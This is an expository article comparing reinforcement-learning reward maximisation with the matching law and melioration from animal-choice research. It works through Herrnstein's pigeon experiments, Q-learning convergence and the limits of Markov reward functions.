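# Reward maximisation and matching: what reinforcement learning says about behaviour and what behaviour reveals about objectives

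## Reward schedules, the matching law and reward maximisation

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn, by trial and error, which actions bring reward. Its textbooks describe such an agent as maximising the total reward it collects over time. Psychologists, who were studying reward and choice in animals long before, found that an animal with two sources of food tends to divide its choices between them in the same proportion as the food it gets from each. This is the matching law, one of the best-known regularities they found, and it describes the animal's choices without reference to a maximum. An animal that obeys it earns about as much food as it could in some settings, but in others it would earn more by dividing its choices differently.

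### Herrnstein's pigeons

The matching law goes back to a Harvard experiment reported in *Relative and absolute strength of response as a function of frequency* (Herrnstein, 1961). Three hungry pigeons chose between two keys, a red one on the left and a white one on the right. A peck could bring four seconds' access to grain, depending on the reinforcement schedule, the rule by which an experimenter or environment delivers rewards for choices. Each key had its own variable-interval schedule, in which a reward becomes available after a random time and stays available until the bird collects it with a peck. Pecking faster does not make the next reward available any sooner. In a variable-ratio schedule, each response has a fixed probability of reward, as on a slot machine, so twice as many pecks bring about twice as much food.

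Herrnstein varied how the food was split between the keys while keeping the total constant, at one reward every 1.5 minutes on average, or 40 an hour. In one condition, each key delivered food every 3 minutes on average. In others, the two averages were 2.25 and 4.5 minutes, or 1.8 and 9 minutes, and in the most extreme condition one key never delivered food. The birds spent 16 to 45 sessions of about 90 minutes on each condition, and Herrnstein analysed only the last five of each.

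In this procedure, pecks also could not earn food for 1.5 seconds after a bird switched keys. Herrnstein called this penalty a changeover delay. Without it, a bird that switches keys will sometimes earn food with its first peck, so the schedule rewards switching itself.

With the delay in force, each bird's share of pecks on a key stayed within about 8% of that key's share of the rewards, and the deviations followed no regular pattern. On variable-interval schedules, a pigeon that pecks quickly and keeps visiting both keys will collect nearly all the available food, however it divides its pecks. So when one key supplied five-sixths of the rewards, the bird did not have to give that key five-sixths of its pecks.

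The exactness of the matching depended on the delay. Two of the pigeons also worked without it, on schedules that gave them about 66% of their food from the red key, and they made only 50% and 56% of their pecks there. The whole experiment was small, with only two birds going through the full range of conditions, but later work has repeatedly found errors in the same direction.

Herrnstein also offered an explanation. Suppose a bird pecks each key at a rate proportional to the food that key gives, p = ke, where p is the rate of pecking, e is the rate of eating and k is the same constant for both keys. The constant cancels out when we calculate shares, so each key's share of the pecks matches its share of the food, even though the bird responds to each key independently. But Herrnstein noted that in older experiments with a single key, response rates did not rise in proportion to food. The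 animals responded too much when food was scarce, or too little when it was plentiful. He concluded that the changeover delay had made the relationship linear with two keys, and suspected that a longer delay might push the birds' preferences beyond matching.

### The matching law and undermatching

Write N₁ and N₂ for the number of times an agent chooses each of two options, and I₁ and I₂ for the income from each. Income means the average reward per trial that the agent gets from one option, counted over all trials, including those on which it chose the other. The matching law is then

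N₁/(N₁ + N₂) = I₁/(I₁ + I₂).

Multiplying out gives N₁I₂ = N₂I₁, and dividing both sides by N₁N₂ gives

I₁/N₁ = I₂/N₂.

Up to a common factor, each side of this second equation is an option's reward per choice, which is its average reward on the trials when the agent chose it. So an agent obeys the matching law exactly when all the options it chooses have the same reward per choice.

In Herrnstein's condition with average intervals of 1.8 and 9 minutes, the richer key offers about 33.3 rewards an hour and the poorer about 6.7. If a bird makes 3,000 pecks an hour and splits them evenly, it gets a reward for every 45 pecks on the richer key and every 225 on the poorer. If it matches, with 2,500 pecks on the richer key and 500 on the poorer, it gets a reward for every 75 pecks on either key. Each key's hourly rewards hardly change when the bird divides its pecks differently, so extra pecks on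 the richer key lower its rewards per peck until it no longer gives more per peck than the poorer key.

Real animals usually fall somewhat short of this. Baum (1974), in *On two types of deviation from the matching law*, replaced the strict law with an equation that has room for error. In the notation now common it is

log(B₁/B₂) = a log(R₁/R₂) + log b,

where B₁ and B₂ are the rates of responding on the two options and R₁ and R₂ the rates of reward obtained from them. The number b measures bias, a standing preference for one option that has nothing to do with how often it pays, such as a liking for the red key. The number a measures sensitivity to the reward ratio. With a and b both equal to 1, the equation reduces to the strict law. When a is below 1, choice shares are less extreme than reward shares, and the name for this is undermatching.

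Undermatching is the normal finding. *Within-Session Matching Analyses*, a recent paper on how people allocate their time between social partners, reports that the many studies of non-human animals typically find a sensitivity of about 0.8, with the equation accounting for at least 90% of the variance.

 

*Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* reports a sensitivity at which an animal that gets five times as much food from one option as from the other chooses it about 3.6 times as often. That is 78% of the time, compared with 83% under strict matching. Herrnstein's two birds tested without the changeover delay were much further from matching. If neither had any bias, their sensitivities were zero and roughly a third, though one condition is not enough to tell low sensitivity from bias.

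More recent data come from tasks in which the better and worse options swap from time to time without warning. In *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward*, Trepka, Spitmaan and colleagues (2021) analysed 189,199 choices by 16 mice and 88,480 by four monkeys. The mice licked one of two tubes for water. One tube had a 40% chance of gaining a reward on each trial and the other 10% or 5%. A reward stayed in place until the mouse chose that tube, so the task resembled a variable-interval schedule run in discrete trials. The monkeys chose between two shapes that were rewarded with fixed probabilities, 80% and 20% or 70% and 30%, and rewards did not carry over between trials.

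Both mice and monkeys undermatched. Slowness to notice the swaps does not fully explain this, because the undermatching persisted to the end of the blocks. Its extent also varied greatly from block to block. Trepka and colleagues list several possible causes, including failure to detect the better option, crediting a reward to the wrong choice, and randomness. The best predictor they found was how consistently an animal stayed or switched after choosing the worse option and going unrewarded. A single measure of this consistency accounted for 50% of the variance in matching in mice and 41% in monkeys.

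### Guessing which light comes on

Probability matching, which is different from the matching law, means choosing an option with a frequency equal to its probability of being right or being rewarded. The standard illustration is a guessing game in which either a green or a blue light comes on in each trial, in random order, with green coming on 70% of the time. *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* calculates that a player who always guesses green is right 70% of the time, while a player who guesses green on 70% of trials and blue on the rest is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

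Ellerby and Tunney (2017), in *The Effects of Heuristics and Apophenia on Probabilistic Choice*, paid people two pence for each correct guess over 420 trials of such a game. Always picking the likelier light was worth £5.88 on average, £1.01 more than probability matching (£4.87). Guessing at random was worth £4.20.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how often people do this. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* describes people as rarely maximising in the two-option game. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) found that people chose the better option about 70% of the time at first, but more often by halfway through 240 trials. The increase was larger when there were three options. Guinea baboons maximised on very similar tasks.

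A probability matcher breaks the matching law. In the game with the lights, green guesses yield 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 rewards per trial and blue guesses yield 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Green therefore supplies 84% of the player's rewards but gets only 70% of the guesses. This is undermatching, with a sensitivity of 0.5 in Baum's equation, because the ratio of rewards is the square of the ratio of guesses.

When options have fixed probabilities, the player's choices can't change the average reward per choice. A green guess yields 0.7 on average however often the player makes it, and a blue guess yields 0.3. Because these averages can never become equal, the matching law can hold only if the player always chooses the same option. A maximiser always chooses green, so green accounts for 100% of its choices and 100% of its rewards, and the law holds trivially.

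A player who always guessed blue would also satisfy the matching law, because the law permits exclusive choice of either option. Ellerby and Tunney therefore slightly overstate the case when they write that the law predicts maximising on ratio schedules. Some further account is needed of how the animal comes to settle on the better option. Herrnstein and Loveland (1975), in *Maximizing and matching on concurrent ratio schedules*, found that pigeons with a ratio schedule on each key usually, though not always, settled on the better key and so maximised their rewards per response. When the two ratios are equal, any division of pecks satisfies both the matching law and maximisation, so an observer cannot tell from the experiment which is at work.

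### Reinforcement learning in one loop

The tubes that Trepka and colleagues gave their mice can illustrate the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, with an artificial agent in place of the mouse. The tube with the 40% chance is the richer side, and the one with the 10% chance is the poorer side.

On each trial the agent is in some state, the information its choice may depend on. Here the useful information is how many trials have passed since it last checked each side. The agent's policy is the probability that it takes each action in each state. It takes an action, left or right, and the environment returns a reward (1 for a drop of water, 0 for none) and a new state for the next trial.

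Choices on one trial affect what is available on later ones, so the agent needs some way of valuing a stream of rewards. The usual one is the discounted return,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward on the present trial, r₁ the reward on the next, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a sense of scale: with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and after 17 steps 0.84. With γ = 0 the agent cares about the present trial and nothing else.

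The action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Suppose the agent's policy so far has been to stay on the richer side. Each visit there pays 0.4 on average, and with γ = 0.9 the value of staying is 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4.00. Now consider one visit to the poorer side. If n trials have passed since the last check, the chance that a reward is waiting is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Meanwhile the richer side gets an extra trial in which to fill, so the agent finds a reward there on its return with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 instead of 0.40. Adding up the discounted terms gives these values:

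| Trials since the last check of the poorer side | Chance of a reward there now | Value of checking it | Value of staying on the richer side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 3.92 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 4.01 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 4.23 | 4.00 |

An agent with γ = 0 would wait to visit the poorer side until the fifth trial, when the immediate chance of water there first exceeds 0.40. With γ = 0.9, a visit is worthwhile on the second trial, because any water left on the richer side stays there until collected.

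The agent still has to turn values into choices. Models of human and animal behaviour usually allow for some noise, so the agent doesn't always take the action with the higher value. *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026) gives the most common formula, the softmax rule, under which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β increases it chooses the higher-valued action more consistently. With the values in the last row of the table, it would check the poorer side 76% of the time at β = 5 and 99% at β = 20. Once it does so, its policy is no longer to stay on the richer side, so the values in the table are out of date and it has to estimate them again.

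All this assumes that the agent keeps count of the trials. Murphy describes the simplest kind of problem, the bandit, as one in which the state never changes. An agent that treated the two tubes as a bandit would know only the average payoff for each side. It could adjust how often it visited the poorer side but not when it did so, and it would sometimes return to a tube it had just emptied.

### Reward signal, learning rule and objective

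The statement that a reinforcement learning agent maximises reward runs together three things that are worth keeping apart.

The reward signal is what the environment delivers, such as grain, water, two pence or a number in a computer. It is part of the set-up and is the same whether a pigeon matches or maximises.

The learning rule is the procedure that changes the policy based on experience. A very simple rule keeps a running estimate Q of the reward from each action. After each reward r, it moves the estimate for the chosen action a small step towards r by replacing Q with Q + α(r − Q). With α = 0.1, an estimate of 0.50 rises to 0.55 after a reward of 1 and falls to 0.45 after a reward of 0. Murphy writes the general case as a function that takes the old parameters of the policy and the latest action, state and reward, and returns new parameters. The function does not take the highest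 attainable total reward as an input. Whether many small updates of this kind produce a policy with the highest return is a mathematical question that depends on the rule and the environment, and in some cases they do not.

A designer or an observer ascribes the objective to the agent as a whole. Murphy defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. This is a good standard for a designer to judge policies by, but the claim that an existing agent is pursuing this goal needs evidence, and behaviour alone may not provide much.

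In the guessing game, a softmax agent that knows the true payoffs, 0.7 for green and 0.3 for blue, guesses green 70% of the time when β is about 2.1. If the odds change to 60–40 or 80–20, the same agent guesses the likelier light 60% or 78% of the time. An observer might reasonably call it a probability matcher, or a reward maximiser whose choices are noisy. A person with the same record might instead be looking for a pattern in the sequence, an explanation that Saldana and colleagues discuss at length. The softmax agent's choices differ clearly from probability matching only when the odds are more lopsided. At 90–10, it picks the likelier light 84% of the time, while a matcher would pick it 90% of the time.

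Matching raises the same difficulty, since it often coincides with maximising. When both options run on variable-interval schedules, it makes sense to visit the poorer one occasionally because a reward will eventually be waiting there. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands* describes matching as optimal or nearly so in such tasks. When both options run on ratio schedules, a bird that sticks to the better key is both matching and maximising.

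Matching and maximising lead to different choices when one key runs on an interval schedule and the other on a ratio schedule. Matching makes the reward per choice equal on the two keys. Maximising depends on marginal income, the change in an option's income when the agent chooses it slightly more often. An extra peck on the ratio key always adds the same expected amount, while an extra peck on the interval key soon after the last one adds almost nothing. A bird that matches therefore pecks the interval key too often to maximise its reward. Herrnstein and Heyman calculated that four pigeons on such a pair of schedules were losing about 60 rewards an hour by matching.

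## The view that behaviour maximises reward

In the more usual matching experiment, both options run on interval schedules, and an agent trying to maximise its reward would often end up matching. People who think that animals maximise reward base much of their case on this. Herrnstein and Heyman's pigeons gave up about 60 rewards an hour by matching, which seems to count against the maximising view, but that loss came from pairing an interval schedule with a ratio schedule.

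People who say that behaviour maximises reward do not all mean the same thing. Some computer scientists are making a claim about what a goal is, and others about what a learning algorithm will arrive at if it runs for long enough. Psychologists and ecologists are describing what animals such as pigeons and squirrels do.

### The reward hypothesis

The most general claim is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis. It states that whatever we mean by a goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, which the agent receives over time. A designer who wants an agent to get out of a maze quickly can give it a reward of −1 for every step it takes inside. For chess, the designer can give +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, and let the agent learn when taking the opponent's queen helps it win.

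In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) combine that hypothesis with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build an intelligent machine.

Sutton's hypothesis is about goals, and an agent can pursue a goal badly. Bowling and colleagues make this point about the many experiments in which people choose irrationally, and it applies to pigeons too. The hypothesis therefore gives no reason to expect a pigeon to earn as much grain as it could, and a pigeon that earns less is not a counterexample.

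### What Q-learning converges to

A reason to expect maximising has to come from the way the agent learns. The values worked out earlier for the two water tubes went out of date as soon as the agent changed its policy. The Bellman optimality equation avoids this by defining the value of an action on the assumption that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards:

Q\*(s, a) = Σ P(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)].

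Here P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R is the reward for that transition. The sum is over all possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. An agent that knows Q\* can maximise its expected return by taking the highest-valued action in every state.

The equation has exactly one solution. Suppose two people fill in tables of guesses for Q\*, and their guesses differ by at most d in any entry. If each puts their guesses into the right-hand side to compute a new table, the new entries will differ by at most γd. With γ = 0.9, 22 rounds cut the disagreement to less than a tenth of its original size. With more rounds it shrinks towards zero, so the tables converge to the same values whatever the initial guesses.

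This calculation requires the probabilities P, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't have. Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan analysed in 1992, uses experience in their place. After each step the agent replaces its estimate Q(s, a) with

(1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

This is the running-average rule from the previous section, except that the agent moves its estimate towards the reward it just got plus the discounted value of what it thinks is the best next action.

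*Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) gives the standard theorem. The estimates converge to Q\* with probability 1 if there are finitely many states and actions, the rewards are bounded, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes α for each state and action must also have an infinite sum, while their squares have a finite sum. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains these two conditions as a balance between following the data and suppressing noise. A step size of 1/n on the nth visit satisfies both. With a constant α of 0.1, the sum of the squares is infinite, so the estimates keep fluctuating with the latest rewards. With 1/n², the steps shrink so fast that the estimates may stop short of the right values. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) points out that an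 infinite sum of step sizes already implies infinitely many visits, since finitely many bounded steps have a finite sum.

This is a strong result, but behaviour can still fall short of the maximum. The estimates converge only in the limit of infinite experience, which no animal has. An agent that has to keep trying every action will keep taking some that it believes are worse.

The theorem also requires the state to contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. This condition fails for an agent that treats the two tubes as a bandit. The theorem also does not cover environments that react to the agent's policy rather than only to its actions.

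### "Reward is enough"

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) made a bolder claim than Sutton's hypothesis that rewards can express any goal. In *Reward is enough*, they hypothesised that pursuing almost any single reward in a rich enough environment would produce the abilities we associate with intelligence.

"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel that acts so as to minimise its hunger. The squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them and remember where they are. It may also have to mislead other squirrels about the hiding places. Another example is an agent rewarded with +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this really well, it might need to understand tides, persuade people to help, and eventually found a company that collects pebbles. If so, the choice of reward matters much less than the complexity of the world.

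Silver and colleagues' best evidence was AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. It became strong at both openings and endgames without separate objectives for either. They admit that such games are far narrower than the natural world. They offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

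Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a single number is too little to account for intelligence. But even if Silver and colleagues are right that an agent which maximises reward in a demanding world must have many abilities, it doesn't follow that an animal with those abilities maximises reward. A squirrel that collected 90% of the nuts it could would need nearly all the same abilities as one that collected every nut it could.

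### Maximising over a whole session

Psychologists who think animals maximise seldom mean that a pigeon makes the best possible choice at every peck. Howard Rachlin and William Baum, whose equation for undermatching appeared in the previous section, argued that one should look at behaviour over a whole session or longer. The schedule determines how much food the bird would get in total from each way of dividing its time, and on the maximising view the bird settles on a division that brings in a lot of food. Rachlin, who worked with economists, treated the animal as a consumer with a budget of time to divide between pecking and leisure. Looking at the whole session helps explain why a bird ever leaves the better key. Some visits to the poorer key are less likely to produce food at that moment than staying at the better key, but a pattern that includes such visits can bring in more food than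 one without any.

The strongest support for this view comes from working out what a maximiser would do on two interval schedules. *Bayesian deterministic decision making* describes the usual laboratory version, which works like the mice's two tubes. At the start of each trial, each empty option receives a reward with a fixed probability, λ₁ for the first and λ₂ for the second, and holds it until the agent chooses that option. Suppose the agent chooses option i with the same probability pᵢ on every trial, whatever it did before.

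Let rᵢ be the chance that a reward is waiting at option i when the agent makes its choice. This is the option's reward per choice. A reward left over from the previous trial is there with probability (1 − pᵢ)rᵢ, because it must have been waiting then and the agent must have chosen something else. Failing that, a new one arrives with probability λᵢ. In the long run, therefore,

rᵢ = (1 − pᵢ)rᵢ + [1 − (1 − pᵢ)rᵢ]λᵢ,

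and solving for rᵢ gives

rᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + pᵢ(1 − λᵢ)).

The more often the agent chooses an option, the less often it finds a reward there. The income from the option is pᵢrᵢ, and its marginal income is the derivative of this with respect to pᵢ:

λᵢ²/(λᵢ + pᵢ(1 − λᵢ))² = rᵢ².

So an option's marginal income is the square of its reward per choice, whatever the value of λᵢ. An agent that matches has made reward per choice equal on the two options, and it has therefore made their marginal incomes equal too. When the marginal incomes are equal, shifting a few choices from one option to the other gains nothing. Since each option's marginal income falls as the agent chooses it more, this point is the maximum. (On a ratio schedule, marginal income equals reward per choice itself and not its square, which is why mixing the two kinds of schedule separates matching from maximising.)

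Take λ₁ = 0.3 and λ₂ = 0.1. The table gives the results for several ways of dividing the choices.

| Share of choices to the richer option | Reward per choice, richer option | Reward per choice, poorer option | Total rewards per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.322 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.347 |
| 79% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.351 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.343 |
| 100% | 0.30 | not chosen | 0.300 |

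The share is 79% under both matching and maximising. At that point, each choice yields a reward 35% of the time, but one more choice of either option adds only about 0.12 rewards to the total (0.35 squared), because most of the rewards it collects would still have been there at the next visit.

In *Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy*, Iigaya, Ahmadian and colleagues (2019) likewise treat matching as the best probabilistic strategy when the baiting rates stay fixed. Seeing an animal match on such a schedule therefore gives no grounds for denying that it is maximising.

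The argument assumes, however, that each choice is independent of the last. An agent that can count trials does better. Suppose it repeatedly takes the richer option four times and then the poorer one once. It returns to the poorer option every five trials, so the probability of a reward there is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. The probability is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 on the first trial back at the richer option and 0.30 on each of the other three. The expected total is 1.82 rewards in five trials, or 0.364 per trial, about 4% more than the best random strategy. Visiting the poorer option every fourth or every sixth trial yields slightly fewer rewards per trial.

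Matching is thus the best an agent can do on these schedules if it ignores its own recent choices. The counting agent nearly matches, giving the richer option 80% of its choices and getting 77% of its rewards there. An observer with only the session totals would have trouble telling the two agents apart, although their sequences of choices look quite different.

### How much there is to gain

The table also shows that reward changes little near the maximum: an agent that chooses the richer option anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time loses no more than about 2%. An agent that undermatched to the usual degree, with a sensitivity of 0.8 in Baum's equation, would choose the richer option about 73% of the time and lose about 0.5%. *The actor-critic learning is behind the matching law* (2008) similarly finds that matching earns about as much as the best behaviour in many practical situations, though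 not on every schedule.

This helps the maximising view because it means that ordinary undermatching is hardly a failure to maximise, but it also raises a difficulty. In Herrnstein's condition with average intervals of 1.8 and 9 minutes, a bird that pecks 3,000 times an hour at random moments would collect B/(1 + Bt) rewards an hour from each key, where B is its hourly pecks on that key and t is the key's average interval in hours. Here too marginal income is the square of reward per peck, so the best division is again the matching one, 2,500 pecks to 500. That division earns 39.5 rewards an hour, compared with 39.2 for an even split.

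The difference is about one extra helping of grain every three sessions. A pigeon seems unlikely to detect a difference this small, and the difference seems unlikely to have kept the birds so close to matching. The calculation leaves out the changeover delay, which makes frequent switching less rewarding, so the real difference may have been larger. Still, a defender of maximising probably has to say that the birds were using some general habit that yields a lot of reward across many environments, and then has to explain the habit.

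Kubanek and Snyder (2015), in *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff*, offer some support for the maximising view. They argue that strict matching seems to occur specifically in tasks where it is optimal or nearly so, which would be surprising if reward totals did not affect behaviour. However, their own monkeys matched almost exactly in a task where more extreme preferences would have yielded more reward.

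### Foraging in patches

Ecologists have long asked the same question about animals in the wild, and their theory uses marginal income explicitly. Suppose an animal feeds in patches, such as berry bushes, that yield less the longer it stays. It has to decide when to leave, and it gets no food while it travels to the next patch. According to Charnov's marginal value theorem, the animal will gather food fastest if it leaves when its marginal income, the rate at which it is currently gaining food, has fallen to its average rate over the whole trip, including travel. The further apart the patches are, the lower this average is, and the longer the animal should stay in each one.

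In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) tested whether artificial agents would learn to do this. Their agents moved around a small two-dimensional world with two patches and could see only the area near them. An agent got a reward of about 30 on its first step in a patch, about 1% less on each further step there, and nothing outside the patches. The patches were 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart. The theorem's formula puts the best stay at about 24 steps for the closest patches and 40 for the furthest. After 24 steps, the reward has fallen to 23.6, which is also the average per step for the closest patches when the journey is included.

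Fonseca and colleagues trained three kinds of agent for 1.5 million steps each. PPO learns a policy and R2D2 learns action values, both directly from experience. DreamerV2 learns a world model, a network that predicts the agent's observations and rewards, and trains on sequences that the model generates.

DreamerV2 came close to the theorem's predictions. In at least three of the four layouts, the best length of stay fell well within the spread of its stays over 25 test runs. DreamerV2 tended to leave slightly late, as animals do. PPO stayed far too long in every layout. On average it stayed longest where it should have stayed for the shortest time, and it wandered between patches. R2D2 showed no sign of learning the task.

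DreamerV2's results support the maximising view, since the agent learned from reward to follow the theorem fairly closely without having it built in. But the other two agents, PPO and R2D2, were trained on the same reward and did not. Fonseca and colleagues credit the ability to anticipate, "rather than reward maximization alone". That may be right, but the comparison is a weak test because they tuned none of the three algorithms and tested the agents only on the layouts used in training. PPO and R2D2 might have done better with other settings. The experiment does clearly show that knowing an agent's training reward is not enough to predict whether its behaviour will be near the optimum.

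### Goals that no reward function can express

The reward hypothesis is precise enough to test mathematically. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagined a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob, and can communicate it only through a reward function. The function had to be Markov, meaning that the reward depends only on the present state and action, and perhaps the next state. They proved that Alice cannot convey some tasks with such a function.

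One of these is to always move in the same direction. Bob is on a grid and his state is his position. Alice doesn't mind whether he goes north, south, east or west as long as he keeps going that way, so four policies are acceptable. No Markov reward function makes all four better than every other policy.

A smaller case with two states and two actions in each shows why. Suppose Bob passes through both states whatever he does, and Alice wants him to take different actions in the two. Actions 1 and 2 contribute f₁ and f₂ to his return in the first state, and g₁ and g₂ in the second. For both acceptable policies to be best, f₁ + g₂ and f₂ + g₁ must both equal the maximum return, M. All four terms then add up to 2M, so f₁ + g₁ and f₂ + g₂ together also add up to 2M. Since neither of these sums can be more than M, both must equal M. Taking the same action in both states is therefore just as good,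 although Alice wanted to rule it out.

Abel and colleagues also drew random tasks in small environments, 200 for each setting, and checked by computer which ones a Markov reward could express. In nearly every setting some tasks could not be expressed, and the share that could fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. People seldom set tasks at random, so this is weak evidence of how often a real designer would run into the problem. If Bob's state includes the direction he first moved in, Alice can avoid the problem by rewarding him for keeping to it.

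Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly what has to be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, or between gambles over histories. The first four of their axioms are the classical ones of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: the preferences never run in a circle.
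- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four axioms guarantee a reward function of a sort, because one can define the reward at each step as the change in the utility of the whole history so far, but an agent might need a perfect memory to compute it. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes this need. If the same experience comes before either of two possible futures, it may weaken the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, but it can never reverse the preference, and the factor must depend only on the experience. Bowling and colleagues proved that, under their reading of the hypothesis, a Markov reward exists if and only if all five axioms hold. Alice's wish for two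 different actions breaks the fifth, because what she wants in the second state depends on what Bob did in the first.

Some sensible goals violate the others. Suppose a taxi firm wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its average risk below a limit. A careful driving plan earns 10 and is exactly at the limit. A fast plan earns 15 but is 1 unit over it, so the firm prefers the careful plan. Now suppose the firm tosses a coin each day to decide whether to drive or leave the car in the garage, which earns nothing and is 2 units under the limit. With the coin toss, the fast plan earns 7.5 on average and is within the limit, while the careful plan earns 5. The firm now prefers the fast plan, which violates independence. No reward function of the kind Sutton had in mind can represent this goal, though the firm could set a price for risk and maximise its earnings minus the price of the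 risk it takes.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three more kinds of difficult task, which involve several objectives, attitudes to risk, or what could have happened as well as what did. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects to the hypothesis more broadly because it excludes goals whose values cannot be compared or measured on one scale.

So the reward hypothesis holds for goals that satisfy the five axioms, but not for everything that people call a goal. This barely weakens the claim about pigeons, because helpings of grain are easy to count and add up, and nothing in these proofs rules out a bird maximising them.

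### Can any behaviour be called optimal?

A more serious worry about the claim for animals is that it may be too easy to satisfy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that any deterministic policy that depends only on the present state is optimal if the reward is +1 when the agent follows the policy and −1 when it doesn't. Silver and colleagues concede that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour in principle. An even simpler method is to set every reward to zero, which makes all policies equally good. The claim that an animal maximises some reward therefore rules out no behaviour. To say something about the animal, a theorist has to specify the reward beforehand, for instance as food.

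If an animal doesn't maximise food, a defender of this view can still say that it maximises food minus the effort of switching, does the best it can with a poor memory, or is prepared for a world that changes more than the laboratory does. Iigaya and colleagues argue that deviations from matching reflect an optimal strategy of learning over several timescales. They may well be right. But if both matching and failing to match can be optimal under different assumptions, a critic can fairly ask what an animal would have to do to count as not maximising.

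The defender's best reply is that costs and constraints are acceptable when the theorist states them in advance, because they then make predictions that can fail. For example, the assumption that the animal can't use its memory of recent choices predicts that it will choose the richer option 79% of the time on schedules of 0.3 and 0.1, and 86% of the time on schedules of 0.4 and 0.1. The assumption also predicts that the animal will not become more likely to visit the poorer option as the time since its last visit there grows. If it does become more likely to, it is using the memory that the assumption ruled out, and should be earning more than a matcher.

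The prediction changes if switching is penalised. Suppose the counting agent loses a tenth of a reward each time it switches. Its best regular cycle is then to visit the poorer option every tenth trial instead of every fifth. It would choose the richer option 90% of the time but get only 82% of its rewards there, so its choices would be more extreme than matching. Herrnstein suspected that a longer changeover delay would have this kind of effect on his pigeons. But studies usually find undermatching, which is the opposite error, so explaining it as maximising would require a penalty for something other than switching.

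## The view that behaviour follows the better-paying option of the moment

In 1980, Richard Herrnstein and William Vaughan proposed a general habit, which they called melioration, that could explain how pigeons collect most of the available grain. The animal compares the reward per choice it is getting from each option and shifts some of its choices towards the option that gives more, without considering whether the shift will change how much each option gives.

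In *Rational Choice Theory* (1990), Herrnstein gives an example from tennis. Your opponent has come to the net, and you can lob the ball over them or hit it past them. Both shots work better as a surprise, but surprise matters more for the lob. Suppose a lob wins the point 90% of the time when the opponent doesn't expect it and 10% when they fully expect it, while a passing shot wins 40% of the time when unexpected and 30% when fully expected. Almost everyone who agreed to answer told Herrnstein that they would use whichever shot was working better, and switch when the other became more effective. None of them noticed unprompted that this could lose them points.

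### The equation and its resting points

Let p₁ be the share of choices that go to option 1, and v₁ and v₂ the reward per choice on the two options. Zschache (2016), in *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games*, credits Vaughan and Herrnstein with the equation

dp₁/dt = f(v₁ − v₂),

where f is an increasing function and f(0) = 0. The share of option 1 therefore rises while it pays more per choice than option 2, falls while it pays less, and stays put when the two pay the same. For any share strictly between 0 and 1, the resting points are exactly those where v₁ = v₂, which is the matching law. The agent can also come to rest at 0 or 1, because the share can go no further.

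An agent that strays slightly from a resting point may not return to it. In this sketch, option 1's share increases from left to right, and the arrows show which way it moves.

```
Stable crossing                 Unstable crossing

v1 \                                           / v1
      \                                     /
v2 ------\------ v2             v2 ------/------ v2
            \                         /
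               \ v1             v1 /

  ->  -> o <-  <-                 <-  <- o ->  ->
```

On the left, when an agent chooses option 1 slightly too often, option 1 yields less reward than option 2, so the agent shifts back towards option 2. On the right, choosing option 1 slightly more often makes it the better option, so the agent chooses it even more.

Two interval schedules produce a stable mix of choices, because each key yields less reward per peck the more the bird pecks it. On two ratio schedules, each key's reward per peck is constant, so unless the ratios are equal, the bird shifts towards the better key until it chooses nothing else. The matching law alone doesn't predict this outcome, because exclusive choice of the worse key also satisfies it. A meliorating bird will leave the worse key if it still samples the better one now and then.

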